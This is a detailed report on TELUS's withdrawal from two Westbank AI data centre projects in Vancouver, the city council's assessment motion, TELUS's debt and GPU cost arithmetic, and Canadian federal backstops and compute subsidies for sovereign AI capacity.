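After the election, Maloney (2026) claimed in the motion *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* that the results gave the council a "clear mandate" to change direction. This was one politician's reading of the result. The motion covered building rules, a bike lane, speed limits and a trial of delivery robots, among other things, but not data centres. Hyslop (2026), in *Vancouver Council Leaps into Action on Campaign Promises*, linked ten of the new council's motions to commitments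 by COPE, OneCity and the Greens, which gives some idea of how many issues were involved.

Published polls give little evidence of what Vancouver residents think of the data centres. Dellplain cites a nationwide Nanos poll from August in which most Canadians opposed government support for building data centres, but gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The result is more relevant to federal policy than to Vancouver's planning decisions, since a person can oppose subsidies without minding a privately funded data centre nearby. A survey reported by Daily Hive found that most British Columbians thought AI put the "human touch" at risk and did not trust it to avoid discrimination. That suggests the distrust at the protests was widespread, but the headline findings were about AI in general rather than these data centres.

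No poll of Vancouver residents about M3 or 150 West Georgia appears to be public. Thousands of people marched, wrote letters or signed the petition, but this does not show what the rest of the city thought.

### The November motion

The new council took office on 2 November. Maloney brought back the data centre proposal for the council's meeting on 18 November. The agenda was already public on 13 November, the day before news broke that TELUS had left both Vancouver sites, so Maloney was not responding to that news.

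This time it passed unanimously. Jäger reports that it tells staff to "urgently develop" a Bulk Data Storage Public Impact Requirement. Before any rezoning or permit, an applicant would have to pay for an independent assessment of:

- water use
- greenhouse gas emissions and possible air pollution
- noise and heat
- measures to limit the harm, including heat recovery
- jobs, compared with other industrial uses of the land

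The list is nearly identical to July's, but the instruction is stronger, because in July Maloney had asked staff only to report on how to develop such a rule. Yi-Kieran added an amendment that asks staff to define AI data centres separately from ordinary data storage. AI equipment uses far more power and gives off far more heat in the same space, so without the distinction the city might demand a costly study from a small storage business or set rules too loose for a site like M3.

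Jäger asks for the work to be done "urgently" but gives no deadline. Other motions on the same agenda are more specific. Orr, for example, asks for a report on tenants' rights by the end of March 2027. Jäger also omits several parts of the July motion, including the special licence, the larger contributions from developers and the demand that staff report before any decision on M3.

Klassen had opposed the July motion but did not vote against this one. This motion was easier to support because it did not stop any project by itself, and TELUS was no longer involved in the Vancouver sites. The council did not adopt the moratorium COPE had campaigned for. Under an assessment rule, a developer can still build if the results satisfy the city, and Jäger's account does not give limits for noise or water use. Councillors would still have to judge what is acceptable for each rezoning.

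### The M3 application in December

The application is still active because Westbank filed it on behalf of the company that owns the property, and TELUS was only the intended tenant. On 27 November, Dellplain reported that the next round of public consultation was still to come.

It is unclear whether the new assessment rule will apply to an application that the city received 14 months before the vote. The wording covers "any" rezoning, but staff have not written the rule yet, and they could exempt applications already under review. The council can avoid the problem by waiting for the rule before scheduling a hearing. It could also refuse the rezoning, even though planning staff supported it in July.

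After the consultation, Westbank would still need another referral vote, a hearing, approval in principle and a final vote on the by-law. TELUS's promised opening at the end of 2026 is therefore no longer possible, whoever the new tenant is.

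## TELUS's change of strategy and its exit from Vancouver, June to November 2026

TELUS left both Vancouver sites in mid-November, four and a half months after Victor Dodig took over as chief executive. It gave no reason. Local opposition probably contributed, but TELUS was also selling businesses to reduce its debt, and filling the two sites with chips could have cost it nearly $4 billion.

### The debt Dodig took over

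On 31 July, a month into Dodig's tenure, TELUS cut its annual dividend by 55 per cent, from about $1.67 a share to $0.75. In its second-quarter results, TELUS (2026) estimated that the cut would save $2.7 billion in cash through 2028, which it would use to pay down debt.

Lenders often compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. At the end of June, TELUS's net debt was 3.5 times its annual adjusted EBITDA. Its adjusted EBITDA was about $1.8 billion a quarter, which implies net debt of roughly $25 billion. TELUS had planned to lower the ratio to about 3.0 by the end of 2027 but delayed that target by a year, blaming price competition and slower population growth.

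TELUS also paid more interest on its debt, $450 million in the second quarter compared with $308 million a year earlier. It lowered its 2026 forecast for free cash flow, the cash left over after running the business and investing in it, from $2.45 billion to $1.8 billion. But it raised its planned capital spending from $2.3 billion to $2.6 billion, partly for its AI data centres. TELUS described the data centre portion as network upgrades and "site enablement" and did not mention chips.

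TELUS reported net losses of $1.8 billion for the second quarter and $660 million for the third. The losses came from write-downs, which lower the recorded value of something a company owns but don't use any cash. TELUS wrote down its TELUS Digital business by $2.1 billion in the second quarter and its health business by $800 million in the third, according to Telecompaper's *Telus reports Q3 net loss of CAD 660 mln; launches new cost-cutting*. The company still had cash to invest, but much less than it had expected at the start of the year.

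On 6 November Dodig set a target of $900 million in yearly savings by the end of 2028. He also wanted to sell TELUS Health and the agriculture and consumer goods business, which were "probably best in the hands of other capital providers", as BNN Bloomberg's *Telus targets $900M in annual cost savings as it sheds health, agriculture* (2026) reports. The first large sale followed on 2 December, when the private equity firm Birch Hill agreed to pay about $725 million for the part of TELUS Health that administers pensions and benefits. TELUS will use all the net proceeds to reduce debt.

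That sale alone will not bring TELUS's debt ratio down to 3.0. The ratio had risen to 3.6 by the third quarter (Blake, 2026, *Telus Sells Pension and Benefits Unit for $725 Million*). If earnings stay the same, TELUS must pay off about $4.3 billion to reach 3.0, and the proceeds from Birch Hill would cover about a sixth of that. TELUS will also lose the earnings of the business it is selling.

Issuing new shares was not an attractive way to raise money either. BetaKit reports that TELUS's share price had fallen by nearly 25 per cent in 2026 by the time the company left Vancouver. At a lower price, a company must issue more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of it.

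### What it costs to own 60,000 GPUs

Under Entwistle, TELUS planned to buy the chips for some of its data centres. Galea and Castaldo report in *The Globe and Mail* that some analysts worried about the high price and the risk that the chips would become outdated.

TELUS did not disclose what it expected to pay. At Brookfield's estimate of just over $30 million per megawatt, the computing equipment for the full 150 MW would cost about $4.5 billion, or $75,000 for each of 60,000 GPUs. The $75,000 covers the chip and its share of the servers, storage and network.

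The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. If TELUS could rent it out for five years and it was then worth nothing, the equipment would lose an average of $900 million in value a year. If customers stopped wanting it after three years, the average loss would be $1.5 billion a year.

Borrowing adds to this. The figures in the table are calculated as if TELUS borrowed the whole $4.5 billion at an illustrative 6 per cent and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over the life of the equipment. The last column shows the instalments divided by the hours customers pay for, assuming they rent each GPU 80 per cent of the time.

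| Useful life | Value lost per year | Yearly loan payment | Equipment cost per rented GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $750 million | $915 million | $2.18 |
| 5 years | $900 million | $1.07 billion | $2.54 |
| 4 years | $1.13 billion | $1.30 billion | $3.09 |
| 3 years | $1.5 billion | $1.68 billion | $4.00 |

At a rental price of $4 an hour, the cost of equipment that lasted three years would use up all the income, leaving TELUS nothing for staff, rent or electricity. Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. A GPU that needs 2.5 kilowatts uses about 25 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a low power price in British Columbia would do little to make up for chips that aged too quickly.

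Chips usually lose value gradually, as newer generations do the same work for less money and owners of older chips have to lower their prices. Suppose customers rented each GPU 80 per cent of the time, and TELUS charged $4 an hour in the first year but had to cut the price by 30 per cent every year after that. Each GPU would bring in about $78,000 over five years, compared with $140,000 if the price had held. Equipment and electricity would cost about $86,000 per GPU, so TELUS would lose money on each one even at that rate of use.

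TELUS planned to add GPUs in stages until 2032, so it could spread the $4.5 billion over six years, at an average of $750 million a year. That is about two-fifths of the free cash flow it forecast for 2026. But if the chips lasted five years, TELUS would have to start replacing the first ones at about the time it installed the last.

The purchases would also have made it harder to reach the debt target. TELUS would have had to pay for the GPUs before earning anything from them, so its ratio of debt to EBITDA would probably have risen at first, in the years when Dodig had promised to lower it. The ratio could have recovered once customers were renting the GPUs, since EBITDA excludes depreciation on equipment.

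### Fibre and powered shells

Entwistle had led TELUS for 26 years and expanded it beyond telecoms into areas including health care and agriculture. Dodig, who came from banking, wanted a smaller company. *Telus Wants to Shrink Itself and Bet Big on Data Centres* (Blake, 2026) reports that Dodig told investors in September that TELUS was "not interested" in acquisitions and would concentrate on telecoms and digital infrastructure, by which he meant data centres.

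Galea and Castaldo write that AI data centres have become more central to TELUS's plans since the change of chief executive. But TELUS changed which parts of the data centre business it wanted to pay for. On the November earnings call, Dodig described two ways to take part without buying the chips.

One option is to sell fibre connections to other companies that build data centres. A data centre needs fast links to its customers and to other sites, and TELUS has a large network. Its fibre construction programme is nearly complete, so connecting another company's building would often mean extending lines that TELUS has already paid for. This would bring in much less income than renting out GPUs, but it would also require much less investment.

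The other is to provide data centre shells, which are buildings without the computers, with secured power. TELUS would arrange the site and the electricity supply, and a tenant would bring its own chips and pay rent. On Brookfield's estimates, the owner of the buildings for a 150 MW project would invest about $1.5 billion rather than $6 billion. The tenant would bear the loss if its chips became outdated.

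Secured power may be the most valuable part of such an offer in British Columbia, where there is competition for electricity. A computing company that already had chips and customers might pay well for a building where it could connect its equipment immediately.

Leasing out shells has its own risks. The owner needs a tenant that will stay long enough to cover the cost of the building, and a specialist computing firm with heavy debts might fail in a downturn. The owner would also miss out on the profit if demand for GPUs stayed high. TELUS would face competition from its rival Bell, which already rents its AI data centres to specialist firms.

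This approach could also weaken the project's claim to be sovereign. If TELUS rented a shell to an American company, that company would own and operate the computers, and a US court could order it to hand over data. A Canadian tenant would avoid most of this problem, but fewer Canadian firms can afford thousands of GPUs. TELUS has not said what nationality it would require of tenants.

Dodig told analysts only that TELUS was assessing the shell idea, so the company may still buy chips for some sites. TELUS was already looking for partners under Entwistle. *Globe says Telus on prowl for data centre partners* (Stockwatch, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Doug French, then finance chief, spoke of "active discussions on certain partnerships" for the data centre business.

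The Vancouver plan was almost the reverse of the one Dodig described. Westbank and its partners were to provide the building shells, which TELUS would lease and fill with its own chips. TELUS would have paid for the chips, which lose value fastest, while the developers kept the buildings. In Kamloops, TELUS already had a data centre with a power supply and a fibre connection.

### How the exit became public

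TELUS's exit from the two Vancouver data centres became public because Daily Hive asked about it. Both companies replied on 13 November, and Daily Hive published their statements the next day in *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre*. A TELUS spokesperson said the company had "decided not to proceed with co-developing" the two sites. Westbank confirmed that TELUS was no longer a partner and said it was going ahead "with a new partnership".

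A second TELUS spokesperson, Richard Gilhooley, confirmed the decision to the *Globe* on 15 November, again without giving a reason. He said TELUS would continue to expand in Kamloops and was evaluating other partnerships and locations for sovereign compute.

Westbank told BetaKit on 16 November that it had already chosen its new partners, who were Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements", and that it would announce them in the coming months. It had not publicly named them by early December. It is also unclear which requirements Westbank meant, since ISED's call for proposals favoured Canadian control but did not require it. A Canadian partner could be an investor, an operator or the owner of the chips, and each role would give it a very different degree of control over the finished data centres.

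Solomon's office referred questions about the decision to TELUS and told BetaKit that Canada remained committed to building secure, sovereign computing capacity. It could do little more, because the MOU was non-binding and Ottawa had committed no money. Since the MOU was with TELUS, Westbank's new partners would presumably need their own understanding with the government to get federal help.

The exit was still awkward for the minister. In May, Solomon had presented the three sites as the first project the government was publicly moving forward. Six months later, the company Ottawa had chosen to work with had dropped five-sixths of the planned capacity.

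### What remains in Kamloops

TELUS is now expanding the Kamloops site to 20 MW by the end of 2028, about 13 per cent of the 150 MW it had planned across the three sites by 2032. On Brookfield's figures, the computing equipment for 20 MW would cost about $600 million. TELUS can afford this much more easily than the $4.5 billion for 150 MW, but it is still almost a quarter of the company's 2026 capital budget. TELUS has not said whether it will buy all of the equipment itself or let tenants supply some.

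It is unclear how much AI equipment is already running in Kamloops. In its first-quarter results on 8 May, TELUS (2026) described Kamloops as its second AI facility and said it was "launching", but the joint announcement three days later put its opening later in 2026. In November, Gilhooley mentioned growing demand at the company's "existing facilities". The plural could mean that customers were already using GPUs in Kamloops, or it could include the ordinary data centre that TELUS has long operated at the site.

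TELUS does not appear to have published the number of GPUs installed in Kamloops, their current power use or the names of any customers. The 20 MW figure is a target for two years from now, so it does not show present capacity.

TELUS has promised more details of its strategy in the coming months. It would have to secure power again for any new site in British Columbia unless the site came with a supply agreement. TELUS therefore has a reason to work with a landowner who already has such an agreement, or to expand its own sites in steps of less than 10 MW, which are exempt from the province's competition.

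### Westbank and its lender

Westbank has stronger reasons than TELUS to continue with the Vancouver project. TELUS can install its chips elsewhere, but Westbank has to find a use for these two properties. It had planned offices on both before the market weakened, and housing would be a difficult alternative. Daily Hive reported in the fall that more than 14,000 new condominiums in Metro Vancouver were unsold and sales were at a record low.

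The developer is also under financial pressure. Daily Hive reports that a court has appointed a receiver for another Westbank site, on Alberni Street in downtown Vancouver. A receiver takes control of a property on behalf of creditors and can often sell it to repay them. Developers usually finance each project separately, so this does not mean that Westbank as a whole is insolvent. But banks and tenants are likely to examine its next building more closely.

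Allied Properties, Westbank's partner at the downtown site, is a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns buildings and pays most of its income to investors. It has also lent money to Westbank, and there is some doubt about when it will get that money back and how much it will recover. According to Daily Hive's *Allied REIT seeks leadership change amid $4-billion debt, Westbank loan uncertainty*, Allied owed about $4.08 billion at the end of September. In the first nine months of 2026, it added $44 million to the total it expected to lose on its loans. It also reported another delay in recovering money tied to a project in downtown Vancouver.

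In response, Allied cut its monthly payments to investors by 90 per cent from November, which will free about $126 million a year for debt repayment. On 11 November, two days before TELUS confirmed its exit, Allied announced that it was looking for a new chief executive.

A data centre at 150 West Georgia would cost about $1 billion to build at its full 100 MW, excluding chips, according to Brookfield's estimate for construction. Allied is selling properties to pay its debts and could not easily contribute much of this, so Westbank's new partners would have to bring either a lot of money or a tenant with a lease long enough to persuade a bank to lend. TELUS, a large company with millions of customers, had been that kind of tenant. Replacing it with a smaller Canadian firm could make the building harder to finance.

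Allied still has good reason to help Westbank succeed. A signed lease would raise the value of the site and of Allied's investment in it, and perhaps improve Westbank's ability to repay Allied. The same pressures might also tempt the two companies to announce a partnership before the financing is firm.

### Why TELUS left

The only direct account of the decision comes from an anonymous source, whom Galea and Castaldo describe as familiar with the matter. The source said that a lack of local support had made TELUS reconsider and that the opposition would have made it challenging to proceed. Events in Vancouver fit this account. The council had postponed its decision on M3 until after the October election, and voters then elected a mayor who had voted against sending the project to a hearing. A motion to require independent assessments was already on the agenda when TELUS confirmed its withdrawal.

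The source's account is believable because delay is costly in this business. TELUS could not promise customers a date for M3, and chips ordered too early would have lost value in storage. However, we cannot tell what position the person held or what other reasons they knew of. A company trying to reassure its investors might also rather blame local opposition than admit that a project announced six months earlier was too expensive.

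Opposition does not fully explain why TELUS gave up both sites. It most threatened M3, which needed a council vote. The downtown site, with about four-fifths of the Vancouver capacity, may have needed only a permit from city officials. TELUS could have dropped M3 and kept the larger site. The proposed assessments would have applied to permits too, so the new council could still have put the downtown site at risk, but TELUS left before it could know how strict the requirements would be.

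The cost of the chips was a problem at both sites. Filling M3's 26 MW would have taken about $780 million of equipment, slightly more than TELUS is getting for its pension and benefits business. TELUS had planned to fill M3 by the end of 2028, which is also its deadline for reducing its debt ratio. Equipping the 39 MW that seems to have been available downtown would have cost about another $1.2 billion, and much more if the site reached 100 MW.

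TELUS could in theory have stayed and found another company to buy the chips. But it would have been renting buildings from Westbank and subletting them, adding little except its fibre network. It can sell fibre connections to Westbank's next partner without taking on a lease. The *Globe*'s source may have had such sales in mind when saying that TELUS remained open to future opportunities at the same sites.

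Quebecor's attempt to take over TELUS may also have influenced TELUS's decisions. Quebecor, a Montreal telecom and media company, made its first proposal in June, so TELUS had a potential buyer throughout Dodig's time as chief executive. On 16 November, two days after the Vancouver exit became public, Quebecor announced a revised cash-and-share offer worth about $31 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebecor makes cash-and-stock offer for Telus worth $31 billion* (2026). TELUS (2026) replied that a committee of independent directors was reviewing the proposal and had found serious regulatory risks in it.

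There is no report that the takeover bid influenced the Vancouver decision, and TELUS had begun cutting costs and selling assets for other reasons. Still, a board facing a bid might hesitate to sign long leases and order billions of dollars' worth of chips, since a new owner could want something else. The bid may matter more for what happens next. Analysts expect other offers after a possible combination of TELUS with BCE, Bell's parent company, also became public, according to Global News' *Bidding war for Telus expected, analysts say, as Quebecor calls out Bell*. Either buyer could revise the Kamloops plan, and a merger with BCE would put two of the main Canadian builders of AI data centres under one owner.

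Most likely, debt and the new strategy made TELUS willing to give up the Vancouver sites, and local opposition determined when it did so. If chips had been cheaper or its debt smaller, TELUS might have waited for the new council. Dodig might also have kept at least M3, which was supposed to open within months, after a quick approval in July.

TELUS's next project should provide better evidence of why it left Vancouver. If it soon orders tens of thousands of GPUs for a town that welcomes them, Vancouver was probably the main obstacle. If it constructs the buildings and leaves its tenants to supply the chips, it would probably have wanted to change or leave the Vancouver deal even without the protests.

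## Federal support for private data centres after TELUS's exit

On 5 November 2026, eight days before TELUS confirmed it was leaving Vancouver, the federal government promised in its budget to help Canadian AI companies get 500 MW of sovereign compute. It may do this by guaranteeing payments to data centre owners, which would put public money at risk if customers stopped paying. On 26 November, Solomon announced larger subsidies for small companies that rent computing power from Canadian-owned providers. Neither measure appears to be a response to TELUS's exit, because the budget came first and the extra subsidy money dates from June.

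### The 500 MW pledge

The government promised to "enable Canadian AI companies to access 500 [megawatts] of sovereign AI compute". It planned to use financial tools such as "backstops and offtake agreements" to "mobilize private capital and expand ...", according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026).

*Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a pledge to bring 500 MW of Ottawa's own AI computing online. But the budget commits the government only to helping companies get access, and private firms could own all of the data centres. Some of the 500 MW could be in buildings that developers would have put up anyway, although the aim of expanding capacity suggests that at least part of it should be new.

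The intended users have also changed. The offtake agreements The Logic described in 2025 were for the government's own use. The new pledge is for AI companies, so the government would take on a risk for customers it does not control.

Ottawa has put $1 billion into the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of small companies' computing bills. What funding supports the 500 MW is less clear. Emily Osborne of the Canadian Shield Institute gives dollar amounts for several other digital measures in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), but none for this one. Even a dollar figure might not be very informative, because a guarantee can cost the government nothing in the year it is signed but a great deal later.

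BetaKit reports that the plan appears to be still under development. Before anyone can judge the risk to taxpayers, the government will have to settle:

- how much of a tenant's rent it would guarantee, and for how many years
- whether data centre owners would pay a fee for the guarantee
- which AI companies could use the capacity
- what "sovereign" means here

Osborne criticises the budget for not defining sovereign compute and doubts that Ottawa will keep the dominant American providers out. The government published a definition two weeks later, but only for the Access Fund.

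### Why developers prefer large tenants

Lenders judge a planned data centre largely by the contracts that customers have already signed. They treat a long contract with a company that has a strong credit rating as nearly certain income, but give much less weight to the same contract with a start-up, which may not exist in five years.

This puts start-ups in a difficult position because they need compute to develop products and attract investors, but they need investors' money before they can commit to paying for years of compute. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, described this to BetaKit as a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem". Mullin helped design the 2024 compute strategy, so he is not a neutral observer, but that doesn't affect the reasoning.

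Strong demand makes the problem worse. Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." Developers can choose among buyers, and many would rather sell future capacity to an established foreign firm than to a young Canadian one. More data centres in Canada could do little for Canadian start-ups if foreign companies reserve the space first.

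The small size of Access Fund awards is another obstacle. The fund has so far awarded 89 companies an average of about $1.3 million. If that covers two-thirds of a bill spread over three years, each company is buying roughly $660,000 of subsidised compute a year. A data centre the size of TELUS's Kamloops site might need $240 million a year in rent, or about 360 such customers, and few developers would want to negotiate that many contracts.

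The government seems to be planning to pool these companies' orders and guarantee a buyer for the compute they have committed to. Pooling would spare the developer much of the negotiation and reduce the effect of a single bankruptcy. It would offer less protection against a general slump in AI, when many start-ups could run out of money at once.

### What a backstop does for the lender

A hypothetical 20 MW data centre whose tenants are all start-ups would cost about $800 million, including its computing equipment, based on Brookfield estimates cited by Torys. The other numbers in this example are invented.

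The tenants sign five-year contracts worth $240 million a year, and the site costs $40 million a year to run. The lender expects some of the tenants to fail, so it counts on only half the rent. It also wants $1.25 of dependable income for every dollar of loan payments. The owner must repay the loan in five equal yearly instalments.

Now suppose the government guarantees the owner at least $180 million a year in rent and makes up the difference if tenants pay less. The lender can count on the full $180 million and also accepts a lower interest rate.

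| | No backstop | With the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| **Rent the lender counts on** | $120 million a year | $180 million a year |
| **Left after running costs** | $80 million | $140 million |
| **Highest yearly loan payment** | $64 million | $112 million |
| **Interest rate** | 8% | 6% |
| **Largest possible loan** | about $255 million | about $470 million |
| **Money the owner must find elsewhere** | about $545 million | about $330 million |

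The backstop nearly doubles the loan without the government spending anything upfront. Only about $25 million of the increase comes from the lower interest rate, and the rest comes from the extra rent the lender is willing to count on.

### What the public could lose

The cost to the government depends on how many tenants fail and whether the owner can replace them. The next table assumes that all tenants pay for two years and that any failures last for the remaining three.

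| After two years | Rent from tenants, per year | Government pays, per year | Government pays, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tenants keep paying | $240 million | nothing | nothing |
| Half the rent disappears, and new tenants take the space at half price | $180 million | nothing | nothing |
| Half the rent disappears, and nobody takes the space | $120 million | $60 million | $180 million |
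| All tenants fail, and new ones pay a quarter of the old price | $60 million | $120 million | $360 million |

The owner bears the first $60 million of lost rent each year, so it has a reason to choose tenants carefully and fill empty space quickly. The guarantee is still generous. If the owner lost half its rent and found no new tenants, it could still make its loan payments and have $28 million a year left over.

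A backstop that will probably never be used still has a cost. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the government pays nothing, a 20 per cent chance that it pays $180 million and a 10 per cent chance that it pays $360 million. The average cost is then

0.2 × $180 million + 0.1 × $360 million = $72 million.

The government could charge the owner a fee of about $14 million a year to cover this. If it charges nothing, it gives the owner and its tenants a subsidy worth $72 million, even if no tenant ever misses a payment.

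In the worst case, no tenant ever pays and the government owes $180 million for each of the five years, a total of $900 million, which is more than the whole site cost. A carefully written agreement would cap the total and subtract what the owner saves on electricity when its chips are idle.

### How an offtake agreement differs

Under an offtake agreement, the government would itself buy computing time. If it agreed to buy a quarter of the same site's compute for $60 million a year, it would pay $300 million over five years whether or not any start-up failed. It could use the computing time or resell it to Canadian companies.

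If the market price halved after two years, the government would pay $180 million over the remaining three years for compute worth $90 million. The government could also struggle to find users for all of that compute.

BetaKit notes that Ottawa has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining projects. Promising to buy compute is riskier than promising to buy metal, because a government cannot store unused GPU hours until prices improve, as it can with surplus copper.

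The budget pledge does not give any company a right to a backstop or an offtake agreement.

### The Access Fund's new terms

The Access Fund subsidizes data centre customers rather than owners. It now covers up to 80 per cent of a company's eligible compute costs if the company rents from a Canadian-owned "sovereign" provider, and up to 50 per cent otherwise, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). The earlier rate for Canadian services was two-thirds.

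These are the amounts a company would pay on a $1 million bill if it received the full subsidy:

| | Canadian provider | Other provider | Discount the other provider needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | $333,000 | $500,000 | 33% |
| **Since November 2026** | $200,000 | $500,000 | 60% |

The discount is so large because the subsidy also shrinks when a foreign provider lowers its price. For the customer to pay $200,000 at the 50 per cent rate, the foreign provider can charge only $400,000, which is 60 per cent less than $1 million.

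By the same arithmetic, a Canadian provider could charge up to two and a half times as much as its foreign rival without costing the customer more. If the foreign company charged $1 million and the Canadian one $2.5 million, the customer would pay $500,000 either way, but Ottawa would pay $500,000 for the foreign service and $2 million for the Canadian one. Part of the subsidy could therefore end up as higher prices. Competition among Canadian providers and careful checks on the contracts would limit this.

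A company's compute costs must be between $100,000 and $5 million, so the largest possible subsidy is $4 million. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, a plan to bring their product to market, and either revenue or a Series A investment, usually a start-up's first large funding round. They also need an agreement with a compute provider. In the first phase, ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* allowed the department to require repayment of some awards. If ISED keeps that option, some companies will save less than the table suggests, because a repayable award is closer to a loan.

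Accounts differ on what the 50 per cent rate covers. In the first phase it applied to non-Canadian services. Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, says the new rate covers other providers based in Canada, which would exclude a data centre in Oregon but include Microsoft's in Toronto. BetaKit mentions no such limit.

The extra $700 million was part of the national AI strategy that Carney announced in June, as CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) reports. In November, Solomon opened the first call for proposals that will draw on this money, for health and life sciences companies. Full proposals are due by 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

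Ottawa has been slow to commit the money, so start-ups that need GPUs within months can't count on it. BetaKit reports that demand greatly exceeded the original $300 million, but almost 16 months after the first call closed, the government had committed only about $118 million. The first $66 million went to 44 projects in May (Government of Canada, 2026), and 45 more companies received $52 million in November.

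The roughly $882 million left in the fund is also small compared with the 500 MW pledge. At the 80 per cent rate, it would help pay for $1.1 billion of compute, or about $330 million a year until March 2030, when Faisal says the program ends. At an illustrative $4 per GPU per hour, that would pay for about 9,400 GPUs running around the clock. They would need roughly 19 MW, which is about the size of the Kamloops site and less than 4 per cent of the pledge.

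TELUS would probably benefit, because it appears to meet the fund's definition of a sovereign provider. If it rented an empty data centre to an American cloud company instead, that company's customers would not qualify for the 80 per cent rate. The new terms therefore give TELUS some reason to keep owning chips, or to look for a Canadian tenant.

But the subsidy does little to reassure a lender, because it helps a start-up pay its bills only while the start-up is in business. A backstop is meant to cover the lender if the start-up fails, but the subsidy would then stop along with the start-up's own payments.

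### How large 500 MW is

Canada has about 300 MW of AI data centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that BetaKit cites. If all of the 500 MW were new, the total would rise to about 800 MW. At Brookfield's rates, building and equipping that much would cost about $20 billion, most of it for chips and other computing equipment.

| | Capacity | Share of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| TELUS in Kamloops, by the end of 2028 | 20 MW | 4% |
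| TELUS's full British Columbia plan, as announced in May | 150 MW | 30% |
| Canada's existing AI data centres | 300 MW | 60% |
| Bell's Saskatchewan plan at full size | 1,200 MW | 240% |

These comparisons could change quickly. Bell wants to expand a 300 MW project in Saskatchewan to 1,200 MW, which would make it Canada's largest data centre. The plan totals $50 billion, or about $42 million per megawatt, which is close to Brookfield's estimate for a building with its computers. The total therefore probably includes chips, which Bell's tenants would normally supply, so Bell itself may need to invest far less.

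Bell's Saskatchewan expansion is far from certain. It rests on a memorandum and still needs customers, power and approvals (Friesen, 2026, *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*). TELUS had secured more than half of its power in May but gave up most of its project within six months.

Mullin told BetaKit that 500 MW would be "quite a lot right now" but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Mullin also pointed out that building plans like Bell's assume a huge increase in AI use. If that increase doesn't come, a federal guarantee for 500 MW would cover capacity that few people want.

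### Foreign companies and other proposals

Foreign technology companies are also interested in Canada. Microsoft already has data centres in the country, and HRD's *Applications open for Ottawa's AI supercomputing program* mentions the company's multi-billion-dollar plans in Ontario. Stan notes that OpenAI has said Canada has the energy and land for data centres. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* that Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with Bell and Cohere, were among 23 companies and organisations that signed a federal pledge in September, promising that their computing facilities in Canada would not raise power prices or waste water.

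Large companies like these can finance a data centre, or sign a long lease for one, without federal support. Their sites would add computing capacity in Canada but would not be sovereign under the Access Fund's definition. In British Columbia, they would also compete with Canadian projects for the limited power available to new data centres.

Ottawa was also in talks with applicants other than TELUS under the data centre initiative. In its May release, the Government of Canada said it was "engaging with proponents of promising projects". Any MOU with them would be non-binding, like the one with TELUS.

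Under the initiative, ISED asked for projects of more than 100 MW, so if it guaranteed entire sites, four would use up most of the 500 MW pledge. It could instead guarantee part of each site for Canadian start-ups and let the developer rent the rest to anyone. That would spread the public's risk over more projects, and each site would be easier to finance if a large tenant with good credit rented the rest.

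### Arguments for and against public guarantees

The argument for guarantees is strongest where a start-up has good prospects but cannot prove them to a bank. A lender that turns the company away loses only some interest, while Canada might lose a successful business or see it move to wherever it can get GPUs. Jaxson Khan of Aperture AI told BetaKit that Canada could gain "a strong competitive advantage" if it set the terms well. Guarantees also let the government support far more construction than it could pay for directly, and they may cost very little if demand stays high.

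High demand also weakens the argument. If developers can already fill their buildings with well-financed tenants, they don't need a guarantee in order to build. A lack of electricity, chips or planning permission is more likely to be holding them back. In that case, a backstop would mostly decide who gets the space, moving Canadian start-ups ahead of foreign companies. That may be a reasonable goal, but it would do little to "expand compute capacity", which was the other half of the government's promise.

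The losses would also tend to come all at once in a slump, which Solomon worried about in 2025. If Ottawa gave the backstop in the example to 25 sites of 20 MW each, or 500 MW in total, and each lost half its rent, it would owe $4.5 billion over three years, possibly while its tax revenue was falling.

Guarantees can also attract the wrong projects. A developer with an excellent site will rent it to the strongest tenants and keep all the profit, while one with a poor site has more reason to ask for public help. Once the government covers the risk, the owner and the lender have less reason to check whether a start-up can pay.

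Ottawa could reduce these problems by making the owner bear the first losses, charging a fee, capping its total payments and asking for a share of the profits if the site does well. It could also start with 50 MW rather than 500 and see how many tenants default. The Access Fund is safer for taxpayers because the government can't lose more than the $1 billion it has set aside, but the fund can't give a lender five years of dependable income. A small, capped backstop alongside the fund seems worth trying. A guarantee for the full 500 MW would be hard to justify until Ottawa knows whether financing is what limits construction.

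In Vancouver, a backstop might have helped TELUS borrow for its chips, but the company would still have had to get the Mount Pleasant building rezoned and secure the rest of the downtown site's power.
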